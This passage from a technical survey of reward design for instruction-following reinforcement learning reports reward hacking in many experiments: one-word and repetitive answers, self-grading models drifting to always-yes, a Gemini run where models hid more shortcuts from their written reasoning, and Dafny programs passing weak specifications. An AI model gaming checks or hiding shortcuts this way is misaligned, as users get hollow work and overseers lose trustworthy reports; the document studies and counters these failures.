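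The new criteria still depend on the judge, so He et al. also trained it on human verdicts. This raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723. The researchers found that a policy trained with the original judge exploited the judge's weaknesses more. When asked for a party invitation with five exclamation marks, that policy kept rewriting the invitation and discussing how many exclamation marks it had.

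A judge is even easier to exploit when the policy grades its own answers. A training update can then raise the reward by making the model answer yes more often when it grades, whereas with a separate judge the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Dash and colleagues call the result always-yes collapse. In their simplest version, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps, which is consistent with the reward rising while the answers got worse.

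To counter this, they kept training the model as a judge on examples with known labels, and added its recent answers if the votes on an item were clear enough (at least 75% yes, or at most 37.5%). They also penalised yes votes on answers that had not passed the whole checklist. With eight votes per item, the best run reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about 17 prompts out of 541. Each prompt had eight answers, each graded on five to eight items, so eight votes per item meant 320 to 512 gradings per prompt.

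A frozen copy of the starting policy can't become a more lenient judge during training, but it may be too weak to help. When Dash and colleagues used one as the only judge, IFEval accuracy stayed at 73.8%. IFDecorator also used the same 7B model as judge and policy, yet accuracy rose by 9 points. Much of the difference is probably because IFDecorator used scripts to check the countable constraints and the judge only for the rest.

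### Deductions for named faults

If the designer already knows how a policy cheats, the reward can penalise that behaviour directly. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and give its choice inside another. It cheated by stating the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or by putting its reasoning outside the block. Their reward is

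$$R=R_{\text{task}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}.$$

When a response follows the required format, $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Neither penalty uses an LLM judge. For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a small language model turns the reasoning into a vector and compares it with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning block.

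Unlike a veto, this deduction still leaves some reward for cheating. A correct choice with no reasoning keeps at least 0.5 if it has no structural fault, while an honest attempt that reaches the wrong choice gets 0.

The results were mixed. The table shows how models trained with and without the penalties performed on 200 questions from the training dataset's test set and 200 from another dataset.

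| Model and questions | Fault rate without, then with | Accuracy without, then with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same dataset | 23%, then 5% | 34%, then 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other dataset | 45%, then 20% | 19%, then 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same dataset | 11%, then 6% | 41%, then 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other dataset | 32%, then 36% | 20%, then 15% |

The rise for Llama amounts to eight questions, so it may be chance. A bigger problem is that the fault rate comes from the same two detectors as the penalties. A policy that learned to state its answer in words unlike the listed phrases would lower its measured fault rate without fixing the fault. IFDecorator's trip wires avoid this problem because they are not used in training.

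An LLM judge could recognise a bare answer however the policy phrases it, but its verdicts would need testing first. When Tarek and Beheshti had GPT-4o and a medical model score 50 answers for reward hacking, the correlation between their scores was zero for the policy trained with penalties. The judges may have disagreed, or too few answers may have shown reward hacking for a correlation to appear.

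Penalising a visible sign of cheating can also hide the cheating. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

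## Rewarding answers that are likely under the request alone

A judge or reward model is a second network that the designer has to choose, store and run. The reference policy, which most RLVR runs already keep in memory for the KL penalty, also holds information about quality. If it were asked only to explain why the sky is blue, with no word limit, it would almost never write "Scattering." Yoon and colleagues use this information in CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which gives a bonus to valid answers that are about as likely, given the request alone, as the reference policy's own answers.

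### The factor that the verifier leaves out

Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ an answer. For a given prompt, Bayes' rule makes the probability of an answer proportional to a product of two factors:

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid x,y)\times p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which a verifier determines to be 1 or 0. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The IF-RLVR reward represents only the first factor.

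If the first factor comes from the verifier and the second from the reference policy, the result is the reference policy's distribution of answers to the bare request, with the invalid ones removed. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proposes this kind of filtered distribution as the ideal target for RLVR because it keeps the relative probabilities of the valid answers.

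As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the optimum under a KL penalty approaches a similar distribution, except that the reference policy's prompt includes the constraint. In the earlier sky example, "Scattering." made up one in 60 of the reference policy's valid answers to the full prompt. Suppose that without the word limit in the prompt, the policy writes "Scattering." once in 10,000 answers and a full explanation of at most 40 words once in 20. Then about one in 500 of the answers that meet the limit is "Scattering."

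### Likelihood inflation

To put the second factor into a reward, Yoon and colleagues use the answer's mean log-likelihood per token under the reference policy:

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Bayes' rule requires the sum of the token log probabilities, not their mean, but the sum favours short answers. Suppose "Scattering." has three tokens with a log probability of −4 each, and a full explanation has 50 tokens that average −1.5. The sums are −12 and −75, so "Scattering." is more probable. It is rare in samples only because there are so many different full explanations. Machine translation has the same problem. The most probable translation under a model is often an empty string, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*.

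The explanation has the higher mean, −1.5 against −4, but repetition can raise the mean. If the policy adds 150 tokens that repeat an earlier phrase, each with a log probability of −0.1, the sum falls to −90 while the mean rises to −0.45.

Yoon and colleagues tested a direct bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell(y)}$ for any answer that satisfied at least one constraint. After training with this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's mean log-likelihood on IFBench rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 that IF-RLVR produced. The average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, close to the limit of 2,048, so many answers were probably cut off at the limit. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71.3% to 17.7%. Yoon and colleagues call it likelihood inflation when a policy makes its text more predictable without making it better.

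The bonus is small, 0.022 at a mean of −1.50 and 0.051 at a mean of −0.68. But if all the rollouts in a group satisfy the same number of constraints, the bonus alone determines their normalised advantages.

Comparing the bonus with a KL penalty helps explain the collapse into repetition. For a given prompt,

$$-\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]+H(\pi),$$

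where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when its answers are varied. A KL penalty therefore already rewards likelihood, but it rewards variety too. A likelihood bonus has only the first part. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. When the score is mean likelihood, that text is likely to be repetitive. The direct-bonus run did include a KL penalty, but apparently one too weak to prevent this.

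Researchers had seen the pattern well before RLVR. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate text of widely varying likelihood. Ratings rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. For example, one continuation of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons had a log-likelihood of −74 and was sensible, while another continuation of the same story, at −14, mostly repeated the opening.

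A likelihood reward is safer if the policy can't write the text being scored. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the log probability of a fixed reference answer given the model's reasoning. This matched or beat ordinary 0-or-1 rewards on mathematics, and did about as well as supervised training on long answers that no program can check. By contrast, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a model's confidence in its own output. Performance rose at first and later collapsed under every method they tried. The direct bonus also scores the policy's own output, although the model that scores it is frozen.

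### CALIF's two reference answers

CALIF stops rewarding likelihood beyond a certain point, which it sets separately for each prompt. Before training, the reference policy writes two answers:

- $y_0$, an answer to the request with its constraints
- $y_1$, an answer to the request alone

The reference policy then scores both without the constraints in its prompt, which gives $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. The lower bound, $\ell_0$, represents how well the model answered the request under the constraint before training, and the upper bound, $\ell_1$, represents its natural answer. Yoon and colleagues reason that if the model already answers the request well, adding a constraint shouldn't require text more predictable than its natural answer.

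During training, let $V$ be the fraction of constraints that a rollout satisfies and $\ell$ its mean log-likelihood. If $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}V, & \ell<\ell_0,\\ V+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[V>0], & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0, & \ell>\ell_1,\end{cases}\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

Each prompt has at most five constraints, so each constraint is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus can't outweigh a single one. Suppose the sky prompt has bounds of −1.6 and −0.9.

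| Rollout | V | ℓ | Position | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-word explanation | 1 | −1.2 | Between the bounds | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| "Scattering." | 1 | −5.0 | Below both | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| "Blue light scatters." written 13 times | 1 | −0.3 | Above both | 0 | −1.00 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | 0 | −1.0 | Between the bounds | 0 | −1.00 |

The repetitive answer stays within 40 words but loses its whole reward. "Scattering." loses only the bonus, so GRPO still reinforces it almost as strongly as the explanation. The bonus matters much more once every rollout in a group passes, because "Scattering." then gets a negative advantage whatever the size of the bonus, as in the earlier group of one good answer and three empty ones. CALIF can therefore undo a shortcut after the policy has learned it.

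This may explain why the size of the bonus had little effect on quality. Yoon and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1, and quality stayed near its starting level at all of them. Larger values gave smaller gains in constraint satisfaction. At $\alpha=1$, an answer between the bounds that meets one of five constraints earns 1.2, which is more than a less likely answer earns for meeting all five.

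Sometimes the constrained reference answer is the more likely one, so $\ell_0>\ell_1$. CALIF then gives no bonus for that prompt. It keeps the verifier reward for answers up to $\ell_1$ and gives zero to those above it. With $\ell_0=-0.8$ and $\ell_1=-1.1$, the 32-word explanation at −1.2 gets a reward of 1, but an equally good valid answer at −1.0 gets 0, as would $y_0$ itself.

Reversals should be common when a constraint hardly changes the answer, such as a rule to start with a verb. The two reference answers and a new rollout are then like three draws from the same distribution, so all six orderings of their likelihoods are equally probable. The rollout gets the bonus in only one ordering, while in three it lies above $\ell_1$ and earns nothing, even if it is valid and useful.

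Meister and colleagues' results also suggest that the ceiling is strict. People gave higher ratings to text whose log-likelihood was within one standard deviation above or below the model's average. CALIF's $\ell_1$ is a single sample from around that average, and CALIF gives a score of zero to everything above it.

### What each bound contributes

Yoon and colleagues removed the bounds one at a time, using Qwen3-1.7B without a reasoning phase.

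| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Mean log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the one-word answer "Scattering." gets the same bonus as a full explanation, and the result is almost the same as under IF-RLVR. The lower bound accounts for most of the difference from IF-RLVR in both quality and constraint satisfaction. Without the upper bound, answers grow longer and more predictable, and quality falls about half a point below its starting level. The strict upper bound seems to lower constraint satisfaction only slightly, since removing it raised satisfaction by only 1.9 points.

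Each bound depends on a single random answer, so Yoon and colleagues also tried estimating the bounds from eight answers of each kind. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average and used the intervals to build a narrower and a wider region. Constraint satisfaction was 28.67 and quality was 4.04 with the narrower region, compared with 30.67 and 4.00 with the wider one. The noise in single answers therefore doesn't seem to harm the results much, perhaps because it averages out over 95,373 prompts.

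### Results on five model configurations

On average across the same five configurations that lost quality under IF-RLVR, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality almost unchanged, from 4.51 to 4.59. IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction to 44.93 but lowered quality to 2.96. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged pairs of answers from the two methods, with each pair shown in both orders, CALIF's answer won 1,065 times, tied 213 times and lost 222 times.

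On prompts where the policy passed both before and after training, quality rose by 0.01 under CALIF and fell by 1.26 under IF-RLVR. On prompts where it failed before and passed afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 under CALIF and 2.05 under IF-RLVR. The second comparison probably overstates CALIF's advantage, because its policy newly passed fewer prompts and those may have had easier constraints. The first is stronger evidence that CALIF prevented an avoidable loss. For the Python function that the IF-RLVR policy explained as "config", CALIF's policy wrote a short valid explanation that scored 7, the same as the original model's.

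CALIF also beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons on the three criteria-based benchmarks, while IF-RLVR did in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, since several metrics count the same answers in different ways, and some of the gains are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Three of the five comparisons CALIF didn't win are on the metric for usefulness and factual accuracy, the one closest to response quality. The average score on this metric over the five configurations was 57.7 before training, 57.6 after CALIF and 51.4 after IF-RLVR. So CALIF preserved usefulness, and its gains came from answers that met more of the other requirements.

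CALIF kept 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction, far more than a KL penalty kept at the same quality. It still fell ten points short of IF-RLVR, which matters to anyone who needs valid output, though some of that gap comes from answers like "config" that a user wouldn't miss. Yoon and colleagues don't report what share of answers were both valid and good, so it is unclear how many useful valid answers CALIF lost. Tülu 3 8B scored 29.78 on IFBench with CALIF. Pyatkin and colleagues reported about the same score, 30, for the same starting model with a reward-model threshold, but the two runs used different training settings.

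### CALIF compared with a judge's bonus

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with an LLM judge. A response with a positive verifier reward got the same bonus of 0.1 if its judge score exceeded the judge's average over the training data. The judge was either the starting policy or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, constraints | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, quality |
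|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied the most constraints with both models. The stronger judge produced the highest-quality answers with both, and for Qwen3-4B even the starting policy was a better guide to quality than CALIF. On the criteria-based benchmarks, CALIF scored highest on all nine metrics for Tülu 3 8B and on six of nine for Qwen3-4B.

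The judges had an advantage because they used the same grading prompt as the final quality test, so their training signal was closer to what that test measures. But they were also at a disadvantage because they applied one threshold to every prompt, like the reward-model rule of Pyatkin and colleagues, whereas CALIF's bounds fit each prompt. A judge with a separate threshold for each prompt might do better, so the experiment can't show whether likelihood is a better signal than a judge's score or CALIF just sets better thresholds.

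CALIF takes less compute than a judge. A judge has to generate a verdict for every rollout, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass of the reference policy over existing text. CALIF also needs two reference answers per prompt, about 191,000 in total, but these are generated only once. When CALIF was trained without a KL penalty ($\beta=0$), constraint satisfaction still rose above its starting level and quality was largely preserved. Dropping the penalty removes the reference policy's pass over the constrained prompt, so each rollout then needs no more passes than ordinary IF-RLVR with a KL penalty.

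### Where likelihood and quality diverge

Likelihood partly predicts which answers people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more likely answer more helpful. They interpret this as a bias towards familiar text, and argue that training on such ratings makes a model tell the same joke about coffee repeatedly. A reward based on likelihood could similarly favour a conventional poem over an original one.

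Likelihood can be a useful signal for judging single answers but a poor target for a whole policy. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that better answers can be more likely within a model's output, even though higher average quality comes with lower average likelihood across whole sets of output. CALIF's ceiling avoids pushing average likelihood up.

LLM judges may also prefer familiar text, so they could overrate a policy trained to write it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from models in their own family, and that this preference shrank by 61% after accounting for how predictable each answer was to the judge. A preference for familiar text probably doesn't explain CALIF's results, because its answers were about as likely as the starting model's, and the direct bonus produced by far the most predictable text but the lowest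 quality score.

A more serious problem arises when a constraint makes good answers unlikely. Given only the request, an explanation of the sky's colour with every third word in French is very unlikely. The starting policy usually fails such a constraint, so its $y_0$ may be an ordinary English explanation with a high likelihood. Every valid answer then falls below the lower bound, and CALIF gives a full bilingual explanation the same reward as an empty answer that passes. Quality on word-level constraints still stayed near its starting level, perhaps because the policy learned to satisfy few of the most unnatural constraints, or because what it learned on other prompts carried over.

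The quality of the bounds also depends on the reference policy. If $y_0$ is "Scattering.", the lower bound falls to about −5 and the next "Scattering." can receive the bonus. A designer who starts from a model that IF-RLVR has already damaged would set many bounds from answers like this. Yoon and colleagues started from models without this damage and with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model's natural answers may be a better guide, but the model may also produce valid, moderately likely and unhelpful answers that the smaller ones didn't.

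## Separating the two rewards by training stage or by prompt

CALIF, like the methods that add a reward model or a judge, scores each answer on both constraint satisfaction and quality, so the designer has to decide how much each should count. Training on the two rewards at different times, or on different prompts, avoids that decision.

In 2024, Tülu 3's developers trained it first on preferences and then on verifier rewards, an early example of separating the two rewards by stage. They stopped the second stage when general performance began to fall. The final model kept its AlpacaEval 2 score, but its IFBench score rose far less than when Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model on constraints alone. Stopping early probably explains part of that difference.

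Stopping early only chooses among checkpoints that training would produce anyway, so it helps most if constraint satisfaction rises before quality falls. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B shows no sign of that pattern. It gained 3 points on IFBench for each point it lost on AlpacaEval 2 in the first 750 steps, and 4 points for each point lost in the next 1,550.

### STAIF: preferences first, verifiers second

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates hard constraints, which a program can check (such as valid JSON), from soft constraints, which need judgement (such as an encouraging tone). Training starts with preferences about soft constraints, then moves to verifiers for hard ones. The dataset has 31,088 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each.

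For each instruction, GPT-4.1 or Doubao 1.8 wrote one preferred answer, $y^+$, and three rejected ones, $y^-_1$ to $y^-_3$. To get the rejected answers, the researchers altered the instruction by dropping half of the soft constraints, dropping all of them, or reversing their meaning. The first stage then minimises an extended DPO loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{s(y^-_i)}},\qquad s(y)=0.1\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

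At the start, every $s$ is zero, so the fraction is 1/4. Training increases the fraction by making the preferred answer more likely relative to all three rejected ones.

The second stage uses GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The reward is the fraction of hard constraints that the answer satisfies. Yoon and colleagues saw quality fall when they used the same form of reward and the same KL coefficient.

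The table gives prompt-level loose accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 27.5 |
| First stage only | 82.0 | 42.5 |
| Second stage only | 82.8 | 41.2 |
| DPO, then RLVR, each on all constraints | 86.8 | 45.1 |
| STAIF | 88.7 | 48.3 |

Using both stages clearly beats using one. Dividing the constraints between them adds a smaller gain of 1.9 points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench. Each result comes from a single run. The IFEval scores may also be slightly too high, because Hong and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the best checkpoint and decide when to stop training. Using IFEval to decide when to stop also can't reveal a loss of quality, whereas a check on general performance might.

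The STAIF paper concludes that its method does not sacrifice quality. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation on a ten-point scale, Qwen rose from 7.4 to 7.5 and Tülu 3 8B SFT from 6.3 to 7.1. But these scores compare the models before the first stage with the models after the second, so a gain in the first stage could hide a loss in the second. This is a particular concern for the Tülu model, which had no earlier preference training. The paper also does not score how well answers to constrained prompts served the request.

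The first stage may do little to prevent empty answers. Its rejected answers come from capable models responding to altered instructions, so most are probably full answers in the wrong tone or style, and few would be like "Scattering."

### Whether the second stage undoes the first

In STAIF's second stage, the reward no longer favours anything learned in the first. As a simplified model of how quickly the effects of the first stage could fade, suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example of a 40-word limit, full explanations earn 0.6 on average and one-word answers earn 1, so the odds of a one-word answer relative to a full explanation grow by a factor of $e^{0.4\eta}$ per update.

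If preference training had made one-word answers ten times rarer, verifier training would undo that in $\ln(10)/(0.4\eta)$ updates, or 58 when $\eta=0.1$. In this model, preference training first only delays the shortcut.

GRPO can reinforce only the answers it samples, but it can sample even rare ones. Two passes over 31,088 instructions with 16 rollouts each produce almost a million rollouts, so an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about ten times. A KL penalty can slow the drift if its reference policy is the model from the end of the first stage, though a coefficient of 0.001 makes the penalty weak.

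STAIF's results show no such reversal for soft constraints. CFBench covers both hard and soft constraints, and the share of its instructions that Qwen satisfied completely rose from 46% after the first stage to 51% after the second, while Tülu's share rose from 33% to 35%. However, gains on hard constraints could have hidden a loss on soft ones.

### PARIF: a quality check in both stages

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, use stages to separate kinds of task, and keep a quality term throughout. They train three reasoning models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The quality term, which they call a correctness proxy, is

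$$\text{Cor}(y)=I_F(y)\,I_C(y).$$

An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, supplies both factors. It sets $I_F$ to 0 if it finds any of eight hacking patterns, such as unfilled placeholders, hollow lists or meaningless repetition. If it finds none, it sets $I_F$ to 1 and gives a score $I_C$ between 0 and 1 for how well the response answers the question, ignoring the question's constraints.

The first stage uses 16,000 instructions with hard constraints only. For $m$ constraints, the reward is

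$$r(y)=\text{Cor}(y)\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i v_i(y),\qquad \lambda_i=1-0.3\,p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group's rollouts that satisfy constraint $i$. A constraint that every rollout meets has a weight of 0.7, and one that few meet has a weight close to 1. This shifts some of the reward towards constraints that the policy hasn't yet learned.

The second stage uses 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one hard constraint, and 5,000 general instructions with at least one soft constraint. An answer now earns a reward only if it meets every constraint. For mathematics, $\text{Cor}$ is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Mu and colleagues also multiply the reward for the reasoning tokens by the average probability the policy gives to the answer's tokens after that reasoning. They intend this consistency factor to favour reasoning that leads naturally to the answer.

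Their ablations use Qwen3-8B:

| Training | FollowBench | IFBench, strict | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.22 | 31.01 | 74.32 |
| First stage only | 67.11 | 35.03 | 68.43 |
| Second stage only | 64.98 | 33.33 | 75.63 |
| Both stages | 69.16 | 39.12 | 74.50 |
| Both, without the consistency factor | 67.87 | 40.48 | 71.25 |

Constraint training lowered the AIME mathematics score by about 6 points, and the second stage recovered those points without losing the constraint gains. Using both stages gave the best results, but their order may not be the reason. The run with only the second stage had 10,000 prompts instead of 26,000, and no run mixed all the prompts in a single stage.

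The consistency factor helped less than the paper reports. Over these three tests and a coding test, *PARIF* gives an average of 59.91 with the factor and 56.36 without it. But the four scores without it average 58.59, so the gain is about 1.3 points instead of 3.6.

On WritingBench, which grades open-ended writing out of 10, all three models improved in both stages. The 8B model's score rose from 7.50 to 7.61 and then to 7.80. This is encouraging because training on constraint verifiers alone has often lowered scores for open-ended answers. But Mu and colleagues didn't run an ablation without the correctness proxy or report a hacking rate, so the experiments don't show whether the proxy prevented hacking. Replacing the judge with Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3-70B changed the four-test average by less than 2 points.

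The proxy might also miss very short answers. "Scattering." contains none of the eight patterns, so only the score $I_C$ matters. In the original sky group, if the full explanation scores 1, GRPO makes "Scattering." less likely only if that answer scores below one third. The judge is instructed to rate how closely an answer matches the user's intent, with no mention of completeness, so a relevant single word could score above one third.

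### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards only at the end

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes nearly the reverse of STAIF's order. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, the developers trained the model with rule-based rewards, mainly for reasoning. They then fine-tuned it again and ran a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. They used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout that stage, but added general instructions and reward-model scores only in the last 400 steps.

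The developers kept this period short because they found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In their example, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming contests fell.

The final stage raised the model's scores on IFEval from 78.1 to 83.3, on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6, and on AIME 2024 from 78.1 to 79.8. Some of the improvement in preference scores may be specific to the way judges compare answers, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that used the prompt format of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. *DeepSeek-R1* lists no constraint verifiers among its rule-based rewards, so its results don't show what happens when a word counter and a reward model give higher scores to different answers.

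DeepSeek trained for the fewest steps on the reward it considered easiest to exploit. For mathematics, that is the reward model, because a check on the final result is hard to exploit. For the sky prompt, the word counter is also easy to exploit, so the same reasoning would favour a short period of constraint training, as in Tülu 3, with the same risk of losing constraint gains.

### Different rewards for different prompts

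*Olmo 3* mixed mathematics, code, constraint and chat prompts in one training stage and gave each type its own reward. GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a judge's scores for chat answers never have to be added to a verifier's scores for answers to constraint prompts.

The balance between the two rewards still depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have constraints, and all the rollouts pass for 60% of those, so only the other 40% provide a signal from the verifier. If every chat prompt gets varied scores from a judge, constrained prompts supply 29% of the groups that affect training. Their share shrinks further as the policy learns the constraints. When advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in *Olmo 3*, types of prompts whose rewards vary more within a group also have more influence.

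*Olmo 3* shows the IFEval reward and both rewards for general quality rising throughout the training of its 7B reasoning model. Yet Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models and found that the later model in each pair gave lower-quality answers to constrained prompts. The later models' answers were also less likely given the request alone.

Both findings can be true because a policy can respond differently to prompts with and without a constraint. It can learn to satisfy the judge with a full explanation when the user asks why the sky is blue, and to satisfy the verifier with just "Scattering." when the user adds a word limit. Training on chat prompts improves constrained answers only if what the policy learns from them carries over. Scoring the constrained answers with a judge too would reward their quality directly, but the designer would again have to decide how to combine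 the two rewards.

### DeepSeek-V4: separate experts, then one model

A more thorough separation trains a different model on each reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for different domains, each with its own prompts and rewards, then training a single student to imitate them. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in the company's previous recipe. With more than ten specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ and weights $w_i$, the student minimises

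$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big]$$

on answers that it samples itself.

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a judge that follows a list of criteria. The policy is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. Dash and colleagues found that a self-grading policy could drift towards accepting everything, but DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations.

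Imitating several experts could in principle combine constraint satisfaction with quality. If two experts have equal weight on the same prompt, the student's optimum is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{E_1}(y)\,\pi_{E_2}(y)}$, which is small if either expert gives the answer a low probability. The invented probabilities below show the effect.

| Answer to the sky prompt | Constraint expert | Quality expert | Student |
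|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation within the limit | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| "Scattering." | 89% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Full explanation over the limit | 1% | 69.9% | 29% |

The student usually writes a full, valid explanation, although neither expert does.

*DeepSeek-V4* instead describes a student that learns from the expert relevant to each task, such as the mathematics expert on mathematics problems. If a constrained prompt used only an expert trained on constraint verifiers, the student would learn that expert's shortcuts along with its skills. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a nearly empty answer to a constrained prompt, so this recipe did not eliminate such answers. The example doesn't show which part of the training produced that answer.

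## Formal proofs and verified programs

When the output is a program or a proof, designers can often make the verifier check more of the task instead of adding other rewards. When the task is to explain why the sky is blue in a set number of words, they keep the word counter and add other rewards, because a word counter can't be rewritten to check the explanation.

A formal specification describes, in a language that a computer can process, what a program must do. It usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets its postcondition for every input that the precondition allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. The proof does not cover requirements that the specification leaves out.

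Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list of natural numbers:

```
method Largest(a: seq<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list is not empty, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The program returns 0 for every list, and Dafny can prove it correct because 0 is at least 0. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the right answer is 5.

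This program is the equivalent of the one-word answer "Scattering.", but here the designer can fix the verifier by adding two more postconditions, that `m` appears in the list and that no element exceeds it. Only the right answer satisfies both.

### Training on Dafny's verdicts

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs for given specifications. Training used 618 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and no KL penalty. A program earned 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. A program that changed the specification or switched off verification also earned 0.

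| Training step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

These figures are average rewards, not pass rates. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the validation programs passed verification, depending on how many of the others compiled.

After step 430, the training reward kept rising while the validation reward fell, which Tan interprets as over-optimisation. The same kind of verifier scored both sets, so the gap shows that the model was fitting its training tasks too closely. Comparing the two rewards can't reveal weak specifications, because exploiting them raises both.

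Tan found the weak specifications by reading the model's answers to five validation tasks. One specification required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan concludes that the reward curve shows how well the model satisfies the verifier, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks". Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

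To reduce reward hacking, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away, then kept 1,149 of them. In a new run on these tasks, validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Scores were lower than in the earlier run, but the tasks were harder and the output format had changed, so the difference doesn't measure how much hacking the filter removed.

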